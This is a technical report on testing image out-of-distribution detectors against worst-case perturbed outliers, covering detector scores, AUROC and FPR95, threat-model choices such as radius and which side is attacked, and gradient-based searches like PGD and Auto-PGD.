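# Testing out-of-distribution detectors with worst-case outliers inside small perturbation balls

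## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what this test asks of it

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that estimates how closely an input resembles a machine-learning model's training data. A system can use the estimate to set aside inputs the model wasn't meant to handle. Researchers usually test a detector on two fixed collections, one of ordinary inputs and one of outliers, and measure how well the estimates separate them. In a stricter test, they alter each outlier, within a small limit, in the way that most increases its estimated resemblance to the training data, then measure the separation again.

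A classifier needs an out-of-distribution detector because it cannot decline to answer. A network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has ten outputs, one per digit. Given a handwritten H, it still divides a total probability of 1 among the ten digits, and since no H appeared in training, nothing in training discouraged a confident answer. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed an ordinarily trained digit classifier letters from EMNIST, a companion dataset of handwritten characters, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91.5%. A confident answer is not a serious mistake for the few letters that look like a 1, such as l and i, but it is for most of the alphabet. A form reader built on this classifier would enter digits that nobody wrote, without flagging an error. Ideally, a detector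 placed in front of the classifier would stop the letters and let the digits through.

The digits in this case are inliers and the letters are outliers, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, define an outlier as an input that the inlier distribution cannot produce. Nobody can check this for real photographs, because nobody can write down their distribution. In practice, people look at the datasets and judge which inputs are outliers, which is why letters count as outliers to digits.

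### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input $x$ a detector score $s(x)$, where a higher score means "more in-distribution". Whoever deploys it picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system accepts $x$ if $s(x) > \tau$. Since future outliers are unknown, the deployer usually sets $\tau$ using only inliers, so that a chosen large share of them passes. Some papers, including that of Yoon and colleagues, give outliers higher scores instead, so a reader has to flip the sign of those scores before comparing.

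The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. A classifier with $K$ classes first computes one raw number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the score is the largest of these:

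$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{k} \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{f_l(x)}}$$

The score lies between $1/K$, when the network is entirely undecided, and 1. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score as a baseline that later methods do not easily beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that the score alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and that random noise can receive a high score. It works for detection only because outliers tend to score somewhat lower than inliers. A detector can therefore still be useful when letters average 91.5%, provided the digits mostly score higher.

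Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with an energy score, here written with the sign that makes inliers high:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant, often 1. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy score also keeps their overall level. Add 5 to every logit and the softmax probabilities stay exactly where they were, while the energy score rises by 5. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave one of its own photographs a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

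Two other families measure distance. They use the features of an input, meaning the list of numbers that the network computes at an inner layer, often the last one before the logits. For the Mahalanobis score, the person building the detector fits one Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) to the features of each training class, with a mean $\mu_c$ for class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the clouds' common width and tilt. The score is the negative distance from the features $z$ of the input to the closest cloud:

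$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_{c} \; -(z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

All classes share one $\Sigma$ because a single class usually has too few examples for a stable estimate of its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) shifts the input slightly towards the closest class, then computes such a score at several layers. The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the assumption that classes form Gaussian clouds. It scales the features to length 1, finds the $k$-th closest training example, and, under the convention here, uses the negative of the distance to that example.

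These scores can be high for quite different reasons, but each depends on the input only through the network's logits or features. If a small change to an image changes these greatly, it can also change the score greatly.

### The ordinary test

The most common summary of a detector's scores on a set of inliers and a set of outliers is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of inliers accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random inlier scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. Suppose three inliers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3. The inlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and perfect separation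 gives 100%.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show how any one of them would behave in use. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers. Lower is better. The two metrics can disagree badly. Suppose a detector scores 94% of inliers above every outlier and the remaining 6% below every outlier. Its AUROC is 94%, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of inliers also accepts every outlier, so its FPR95 is 100%.

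The outliers come from datasets collected for other purposes. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on handwritten characters, typeface letters, greyscale photographs and random noise, and a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of scenes. Liu and colleagues used six outlier sets, including textures, house numbers and places. Several sets are better than one because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a detector that rejects cats may still accept dogs. They add that even a single set has gaps, since a finite collection of cat photographs omits most combinations of fur, eyes and lighting.

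The ordinary test can also miss failures very close to the images it uses. Each test image is one point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the test scores only that point, not the points around it. The detector may reject an outlier but accept a nearby image that looks identical to it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a chimpanzee. Their classifiers had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include dogs, cats and horses but no apes. An ordinarily trained network was overconfident about the chimpanzee. Another network was trained with Outlier Exposure, which teaches a classifier to be unconfident on a large auxiliary set of outliers. It had low confidence on the photograph, which an ordinary test would have counted as a success. The researchers then searched for the altered image that raised this network's confidence most, changing each pixel value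 by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a change, about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, is hardly visible, but it made the network overconfident.

Two of the other classifiers in the comparison kept their confidence low on the altered image. The search targeted the Outlier Exposure network, so this is weak evidence of how either classifier would do against a search aimed at it. For one of them, a network trained with the researchers' own method, a proof shows that confidence stays below 22.7% on every image within the same distance of the original chimpanzee image. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

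### The worst case as an optimisation problem

We can describe the chimpanzee search in general terms by treating an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single coordinate, and the l-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ contains every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Despite its name, the ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, so all coordinates may change at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

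For an outlier $x$, the test asks for the solution of

$$\text{maximise } s(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \;\text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, d$$

The second condition keeps $x'$ a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The solution $x^*$ is the worst-case outlier, and $s(x^*)$ is the worst-case score. The detector rejects the whole ball exactly when $s(x^*) \le \tau$, so one score per outlier is enough to check any threshold. The test leaves inliers unchanged. The radius must be small enough that everything in the ball is still an outlier, just as the altered chimpanzee is still plainly a chimpanzee. Otherwise, the test would penalize a detector for correctly accepting an inlier.

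Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across coordinates. Suppose the score is roughly linear near $x$, with slope $g_i$ in coordinate $i$. Ignoring coordinates already close to 0 or 1, the best permitted change moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If each coordinate instead moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the gains and losses largely cancel, and the typical effect is only $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. When all slopes have the same size, the best change has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of the random one, or about 55 times for a small colour image. A detector can therefore appear stable under random noise of a given size and fail under a chosen change of the same size.

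Real scores are not linear, and the ball has $2^{3072}$ corners, which is too many to try. A practical search follows the score's gradient upward step by step and returns the highest-scoring image it finds. That image's score can be lower than the true maximum, which makes the detector look better than it is. A mathematical proof, where one is available, gives an upper bound on the maximum.

The problem resembles the better-known one of adversarial examples, in which an attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog until a classifier labels it as something else. That attack starts from an inlier with a correct label and succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong one. An outlier has no correct label, so the attack succeeds if the detector accepts the image as an inlier, whatever label the classifier gives it.

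### Where the test came from

The first step towards this test was a search for fooling images that was not confined to a perturbation ball. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that randomly mutated a population of images and kept those a classifier labelled with the highest confidence. They also used gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the confidence. Starting from random pixels, evolution produced patterns that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that no person would recognise as digits. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained digit networks with these "fooling images" as an extra class. The retrained networks learned to recognise the old images, but a new round of evolution fooled them again. A detector that handles any fixed list of bad inputs can likewise fail on new ones, and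 the ordinary test of a detector uses a fixed list.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, put the search inside the training loop. They started with a theorem that, for a very common type of network and under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor drives the confidence towards 100%. Valid images cannot be scaled without limit, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but it gave reason to doubt that adjusting the softmax output afterwards would be enough. They therefore generated noise images, searched the l-infinity ball around each for the point of highest confidence, and trained the network to be unconfident there. To evaluate the network, they ran a longer search around new noise images and reported AUROC and FPR95 on the points it found. This evaluation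 already contains most of the present test, but only for noise images.

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) started from photographs as well as noise, and attacked existing detectors along with classifiers. They gave two reasons for limiting the size of the perturbation even when the input is already out of distribution. An attacker may need to preserve what the picture shows, for instance when trying to make a content filter flag a harmless image. The limit also makes it possible to measure how close damaging inputs lie to an arbitrary outlier. Their attacks aimed at a class fixed in advance, and they counted how often an image reached it. Evading a detector that thresholds the softmax probability means producing a confident wrong prediction. With a distance-based score, an input can do one without the other, which is a good reason to maximise the detector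 score itself.

Bitterwolf and colleagues combined these pieces by searching the ball around each outlier in an ordinary test set for the valid image with the highest confidence. They then computed the AUROC of unaltered inliers against the highest confidences found. They called the result the adversarial AUC, which this report calls adversarial AUROC. They used softmax confidence as the detector score, but the procedure doesn't depend on that choice, and Yoon and colleagues later formulated the same problem for an arbitrary detector score.

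## Deciding which inputs may change and by how much

The threat model of a test specifies which inputs an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In the chimpanzee search, Bitterwolf and colleagues let each pixel value of an outlier change by up to 0.01 and assumed the attacker had full access to the network. Other groups have used different threat models, and the same detector can look almost perfect under one and useless under another, so a tester should choose the threat model before starting a search.

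### Raising outliers, lowering inliers, or both

An attacker may want a detector to accept an outlier or to reject an inlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If an attacker alters a picture of a mailbox until the detector accepts it, the classifier may report a stop sign. The car may also fail to stop at a real stop sign that the attacker has altered so that the detector rejects it.

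Write $B(x)$ for the valid images in the ball around $x$, and draw an inlier $x$ and an outlier $z$ at random. Leaving ties aside, an attack on outliers only gives the AUROC

$$P\Big(s(x) > \max_{z' \in B(z)} s(z')\Big)$$

and an attack on both sides gives

$$P\Big(\min_{x' \in B(x)} s(x') > \max_{z' \in B(z)} s(z')\Big)$$

A detector may rank an inlier above an outlier when an attacker perturbs either one alone, but not when the attacker perturbs both. Suppose the inlier scores 0.9, the outlier scores 0.3, and an attacker can move either score by 0.4. Raising only the outlier's score gives 0.9 for the inlier and 0.7 for the outlier, and lowering only the inlier's gives 0.5 and 0.3, so the inlier still ranks higher in both cases. Changing both gives 0.5 and 0.7, which reverses the ranking. Because attacking both inputs can only add ranking errors, the two-sided AUROC is never above either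 one-sided value. The two-sided value alone doesn't show whether changes to inliers or outliers lowered it more.

Researchers disagree about whether attacking inliers is fair, because they disagree about whether a slightly altered inlier is still an inlier. Chen and colleagues hold that it is. They permit changes that preserve both what a picture shows and the distribution it belongs to, and they count small l-infinity changes among these. This assumes the point in dispute, but they also give some evidence. They altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to fool a classifier, then ran nine detectors on the results, each set to accept 95% of ordinary inliers. The detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the altered images, not far from the 5% of ordinary inliers they would reject. The evidence is weak, because an attack on a classifier tends to produce a confident wrong answer, and most of the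 nine detectors accept whatever makes the classifier confident. It also shows only how detectors treat such images, which may differ from how they should treat them.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attack only outliers. They agree that an inlier with a change like camera noise remains an inlier, but argue that other changes of the same size can make an image so atypical that a detector would be right to reject it. This problem doesn't arise for outliers, because an imperceptible change shouldn't move an unrelated image into the inlier distribution. They also note that training a network to resist attacks on inliers usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, but this affects how to build a detector more than how to test one.

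If an outlier is an input that the inlier distribution cannot produce, as Yoon and colleagues define it, Meinke and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a camera is very unlikely to produce a noise pattern computed to fool one particular network. But for the car, rejecting a stop sign is dangerous whatever we call the altered picture. The choice of which inputs to alter should depend on whether an attacker can reach legitimate inputs and how much harm a rejection does. An outlier-only result describes how well a detector rejects altered outliers when legitimate inputs are left alone, while a two-sided result describes a system in which the attacker can tamper with every input.

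Chen, Li and colleagues, who gave the traffic-sign example, have used both designs. Their 2020 paper, *ATOM*, counts false rejections on unaltered inliers, and counts an outlier as a false acceptance if the detector accepts any permitted version of it. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) lists the failure to attack inliers among the weaknesses of earlier evaluations. It illustrates the risk with a small network that separates points in a plane. When only the outliers were attacked during training, the network's boundary ended up closer to the inliers wherever outliers lay nearby. The network became slightly better at rejecting altered outliers, but some inliers were now so close to the boundary that a small change could get them rejected. A test that alters only outliers would measure the improvement but not this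 added risk. Even a tester who agrees with Meinke and colleagues should therefore check that the detector still accepts inliers with ordinary camera noise.

Reporting attacks on inliers and attacks on outliers separately avoids much of the difficulty. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, do this for several detectors, including PRO, which searches near each image for a lower score and uses that score instead. For one version of PRO on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 56.0% when an attack of radius 8/255 lowered inlier scores, and 10.5% when an attack of the same radius raised outlier scores. Reporting only the attack on inliers would have hidden most of the weakness. *HALO* (2025) makes the direction a setting in its attack procedures, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds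 on the finding that attacking inliers and outliers together badly degrades detection.

### The radius

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so multiplying a radius on the 0–1 scale by 255 gives the largest allowed change in a pixel's grey level, or in its red, green or blue level for a colour image. The table lists the radii used in several studies. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, GTSRB contains German traffic signs, CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs of nine types of animals.

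| Study | Inliers | Radius | Grey levels | Side attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Outliers |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | SVHN | 0.03 | 7.65 | Outliers |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 2.55 | Outliers |
| Chen and colleagues, main results | GTSRB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 1 | Both together |
| Chen and colleagues, further results | GTSRB, CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 3/255, 4/255 | 2, 3, 4 | Both together |
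| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 2.55 | Outliers |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 8 | Each alone, and both |
| Stoica and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 2, 4, 8 | Each alone |

The largest radius in the table is more than 76 times the smallest. Some values that look different are close, such as 0.03 and 8/255. Others are slightly larger than a stored image can use. For example, a radius of 0.01 allows a change of 2.55 levels during a search, but saving the result as an ordinary image file limits the change to two whole levels.

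MNIST can take a much larger radius than CIFAR-10 because its digits are nearly pure white strokes on black. After a change of up to 0.3, white strokes are still at 0.7 or above and the black background at 0.3 or below, so a person can read the digit. But at a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so if an attacker could change both inliers and outliers, no detector could separate any inlier from any outlier.

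A tester also has to measure the radius on the right scale. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide the result by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.01 after the division corresponds to a change of 0.0025 in the image, which is less than one grey level.

Adversarial AUROCs at different radii aren't comparable because the balls are nested. Every image within 1/255 of an outlier is also within 8/255 of it, so as the radius grows, the worst-case score can't fall and the true adversarial AUROC can't rise. A detector that fails at one radius therefore also fails at every larger one. If one detector has an AUROC of 80% at 1/255 and another has 60% at 8/255, we can't tell from those figures which is better.

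Which radius to use depends partly on whether the aim is to break a detector or to show that a defence works. Chen and colleagues stress that changes of 1/255 are enough to break common detectors, and a small radius makes that finding stronger. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object to 1/255 as a basis for claiming that a defence works, and they are right to ask for a larger radius there, since a CIFAR-10 image looks the same to a person even at 8/255.

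How fast the AUROC falls depends on the detector. When Chen and colleagues attacked both inliers and outliers in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the AUROC of a network trained with Outlier Exposure fell from 98.5% without an attack to 25.1% at a radius of 1/255, 6.0% at 2/255 and 1.5% at 4/255. Networks trained with their own method, ALOE, which includes altered inliers and outliers in training, fell from 98.3% to 91.3%, 83.3% and 75.5% at the same radii. At 3/255, the ALOE figure was 73.5%, lower than at 4/255. A fixed network's true worst-case AUROC cannot rise with the radius, so either the search at 4/255 missed the worst case or the researchers trained a separate network for each radius.

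Changing the radius can reverse a ranking. Stoica and colleagues propose a detector, ROSS, that scores 25 noisy copies of an input and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Among the noise levels tested on CIFAR-10, weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.025) gave an AUROC of 77.7% when outliers were attacked at 2/255, and strong noise (0.25) gave 57.7%. At 8/255, the weak-noise version fell to 18.9%, while the strong-noise version still had 50.5%. These values may all be too high, because the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score rather than that of ROSS itself. Even so, a tester who used only 2/255 would choose the weak-noise version, which does much worse at 8/255.

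The training radius also matters for a defended detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their defended networks at the same radii they later tested. A network trained at 1/255 would be at a disadvantage in that comparison, no matter how good its training method was. Meinke and colleagues retrained two rival methods under their own threat model, which removed this difference.

### Whether the altered outlier is still an outlier

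If the original image is an inlier, the ball around it contains an inlier however small the radius. A large radius may also allow a perturbation that turns a borderline outlier into an inlier.

Letters and digits show both problems. Some handwritten letters already pass for digits. A change of 0.3 can also add a faint grey stroke to a black background, perhaps enough to make a u look closed at the top and more like a 0. Among the 13 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on MNIST at this radius, the best adversarial AUROC against letters was 63.1%, compared with 98.4% against pictures of clothing. Some of that gap must come from detectors accepting altered letters that are still plainly letters, but some may come from images that a person would also accept as digits. The AUROC doesn't distinguish the two.

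Suppose 5% of a supposed outlier set are really inliers, and a perfect detector scores them like other inliers. Half of their comparisons with the inlier set count as correct, so the ordinary AUROC is 97.5%. If an attack then raises all their scores above those of every unaltered inlier, the adversarial AUROC drops to 95%, although the detector has made no mistake.

The same contamination can occur in the auxiliary outliers used for training. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images that includes CIFAR-10. They removed the CIFAR-10 images, but other pictures of the same ten classes remained. When they trained a network to keep its worst-case confidence low around every auxiliary image, its ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 70.0%, compared with 85.6% when they applied this requirement only to the easier 80% of auxiliary images. They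 attribute the lower AUROC to the remaining pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, which is plausible because a network trained to have low confidence on some pictures of dogs will be less confident on dogs in general.

Photographs often show more than one thing, which makes it harder to separate outliers from inliers. Meinke and colleagues tested networks for Restricted ImageNet, whose animals include insects, using a dataset of flowers as outliers. They report that flowers are hard to separate provably from photographs of insects on flowers. A flower photograph that includes a bee is arguably an inlier.

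A tester can reduce these errors by having people look through the outlier set and remove any inliers before the search. Removing images only after an attack has succeeded on them would bias the result, because nobody would check the images the detector handled well. A sample of the altered images is still useful to check afterwards, because if many of them now resemble inliers, the radius is too large for that dataset.

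### Near and far outlier sets

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for these detectors, divides outlier sets into near and far. Stoica and colleagues explain that near outliers differ from the inliers mainly in subject, while far outliers also differ in the kind of image. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both collections of small photographs of objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

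The choice of set can change a result as much as the choice of radius. The next table shows results for two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, before and after an attack on the outliers at a radius of 0.01. CCU is a training method that models the density of the training data so that the network's confidence falls on inputs far from that data.

| Network | Measure | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Classrooms | Uniform noise |
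|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | Ordinary AUROC | 92.4% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | Adversarial AUROC | 11.0% | 3.7% | 20.0% | 75.7% |
| CCU | Ordinary AUROC | 93.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| CCU | Adversarial AUROC | 23.3% | 14.8% | 38.2% | 100.0% |

CCU would look perfect if tested only on noise and hopeless if tested only on house numbers. Its average over the four sets, 44.1%, doesn't represent its behaviour on any of them. A far set can also be harder than a near one. Both networks separate house numbers from inliers better than they separate CIFAR-100 in the ordinary test, but worse after the attack. A tester therefore can't run the attack on the near sets alone and assume that the far ones are safe.

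Averages from different papers may also cover different kinds of outliers. Both 2020 papers by Chen and colleagues average over the same six sets for CIFAR-10: house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes. All six would count as far outliers by OpenOOD's standard. Stoica and colleagues average over two near sets and four far ones, so their averages would not be comparable with the earlier ones even at the same radius.

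The description of the test should also include the auxiliary outliers. Meinke and colleagues replaced 80 Million Tiny Images with OpenImages because of concerns about offensive labels. With OpenImages, every method they tried struggled to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

Strong attacks are slow, so testers often run them on only part of each outlier set. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from most sets. Meinke and colleagues attacked 1,000 per set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, except for the 300 classroom pictures, and 400 per set for Restricted ImageNet. They fixed these subsets in advance and used all the inliers.

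### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the network's parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the score. An attacker with less access may only be able to submit images and read the scores. Meinke and colleagues include one such attack, Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. An attacker who cannot query the detector at all can prepare images against a different network and hope that they also fool the detector.

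The worst-case outlier does not depend on how much access an attacker has to the network. To estimate its score, a tester should therefore assume full access and use the weaker attacks as additional attempts, keeping the highest score found for each outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues used transfer in this way, starting a new search on the network under test from the best images found against every other network. Without this step, one of their networks would have looked much more robust than it was.

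Full access is of limited use if the attack has the wrong target. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier defence papers for attacking the classifier and then reporting the detector's performance.

A test with a restricted attacker can still be useful when the restriction matches the deployment. In *ATOM*, for example, one black-box attacker makes 75 corrupted versions of an outlier, which may fall outside a small ball, and submits the one that the detector scores as most in-distribution. Results from such a test apply only to attackers with the same limits. Stoica and colleagues found that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS at radii up to 8/255. That is reassuring if the parameters will stay secret, but the ball may still contain an image that ROSS would accept.

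## Searching the ball for the worst-case outlier

For some scores a formula gives the worst-case outlier directly. The simplest is a linear score, $s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds the results. The best change described earlier for a roughly linear score is then exact:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad s(x^*) = s(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

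Here $\text{sign}(w)$ replaces each weight with $+1$ or $-1$, so every coordinate moves in the direction that raises the score. The result is still the exact worst case after clipping each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each value can change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by the full amount in the direction that raises the score adds only about 0.0003 per value, but about 0.96 in total. If each value instead moves up or down by that amount at random, the score typically changes by only about 0.017 (one standard deviation). If the threshold is 0.5 above the outlier's original score, the first change crosses it, while a random change would have to land almost 29 standard deviations above its average to do so.

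The formula comes from work on classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied it to a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. The model passes a linear score through a fixed increasing function, so the image in the ball with the highest linear score also has the highest output. At a radius of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

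Softmax confidence is harder to maximize even when every logit is linear, because a change that raises one logit may raise others too. For a single class $k$, the log probability is $-\log \sum_l e^{f_l(x) - f_k(x)}$. With linear logits this function is concave, so any local maximum is also global. A tester can solve the problem once for each class and keep the highest result. In a deep network the logits are nonlinear, and an uphill search can stop at a local maximum that isn't global.

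### Projected gradient descent

Very close to a given image, a network's score is still roughly linear. Its gradient lists the slope for each pixel, and backpropagation computes all 3,072 slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating these slopes as the weights of a linear score and taking a single signed step of size $\varepsilon$, which they named the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. Despite the name, the version here climbs:

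1. Start from the outlier $x$, or from a random valid image in the ball around it.
2. Compute the detector score of the current image and the gradient of that score.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size $\eta$ in the direction of its slope.
4. Return any value that has left the permitted interval, from $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$, to the nearest end of that interval. This is the projection.
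5. Score the new image and save it if it beats every image so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the saved image.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.02 and the radius is 0.03. Its permitted interval runs from 0 to 0.05. If the pixel has reached 0.04 and the next step adds 0.02, the projection reduces it from 0.06 to 0.05.

Step 5 adds almost no computation, since the search already scores each image, and it guards against steps that overshoot a peak. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm instead returns the last image, which may score lower than an earlier one.

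With a fixed step size, a larger radius needs more steps. Chen and colleagues took ten steps of 1/255. At a radius of 1/255, a pixel can cross its whole interval in two steps. At 4/255, crossing takes eight steps, which leaves only two for corrections. Ten steps are enough to show that an undefended detector fails, because a stronger search could only make its result worse, but they are weak evidence that a defended detector is robust. The limited search may also help explain why ALOE seemed to do better at 4/255 than at 3/255.

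Different starting points can lead to different peaks, so testers usually repeat the search from several. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined how much the starting point mattered for classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 images. The classifier's loss (a measure of its error) levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together across 100,000 restarts. The restarts could still have missed a rare higher peak. They also began near inliers, whereas near an outlier the gradient may be zero at every point the search reaches.

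### Auto-PGD

A fixed step size is a compromise between large steps, which explore the ball but jump over narrow peaks, and small steps, which climb a nearby peak but may never reach a better one. Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

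The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole ball. Each later move combines 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous move, so the search keeps some of its direction. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the score.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best score hasn't improved since.

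After halving, the search returns to the best image so far and continues from there.

The checkpoints become more frequent as the search goes on. In a run of 500 steps, they fall at steps 110, 205, 285, 350, 400, 435, 465 and 495. At the second checkpoint, the step size halves if 71 or fewer of the 95 steps since the first raised the score. Halving at all eight checkpoints would shrink it from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/128$. The user chooses only the total number of steps, so a defence's developer has less opportunity to report a flattering result by choosing a poor step size.

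Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained for robustness in the l-infinity ball. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers. The average gain was small, with accuracy under attack at 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the version of PGD that most often did best. Switching Auto-PGD to a loss that ignores the overall scale of the logits lowered accuracy to 48.5%, a much larger effect than that of the step-size rule.

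### What a strong search costs

Bitterwolf and colleagues changed Auto-PGD's objective to the classifier's confidence and ran it with 500 steps and 5 random restarts on each of 1,000 outliers per dataset. They added backtracking, which returns the search to its previous image when a step does not help.

The ordinary test needs one forward pass per image. The worst-case search needs one gradient per step, which adds up to 2,500 gradient evaluations for a single outlier and 2.5 million for a set of 1,000. That is as many forward and backward passes as training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs. The four outlier sets for CIFAR-10, one of which has only 300 images, need about 8 million evaluations per network, and the comparison covered 13 networks.

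Attacking only part of each outlier set saves time and loses little precision. Ignoring ties, AUROC is the share of inliers that score higher than an outlier, averaged over the outliers. Each share lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation across outliers is at most 0.5. With 1,000 randomly chosen outliers, the standard error from sampling them is at most $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. A weak search can cause a much larger error, always in the detector's favour, so extra computing time is usually better used on the search than on more outliers.

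The search around an outlier can stop once an altered version scores above every inlier in the test, because a higher score can't change the AUROC.

### Matching the objective to the detector

The procedure stays the same for other detectors, but the search has to climb the score that the detector actually uses.

For softmax confidence, a tester can maximise either the confidence or its logarithm. Both have the same worst-case image, and their gradients have the same sign in every coordinate, so a search with signed steps follows the same path for either, apart from rounding. The search tends to strengthen whichever class already has the highest confidence, although another class might reach a higher confidence elsewhere in the ball. Running a separate search for each class reduces the risk of missing that higher value but multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

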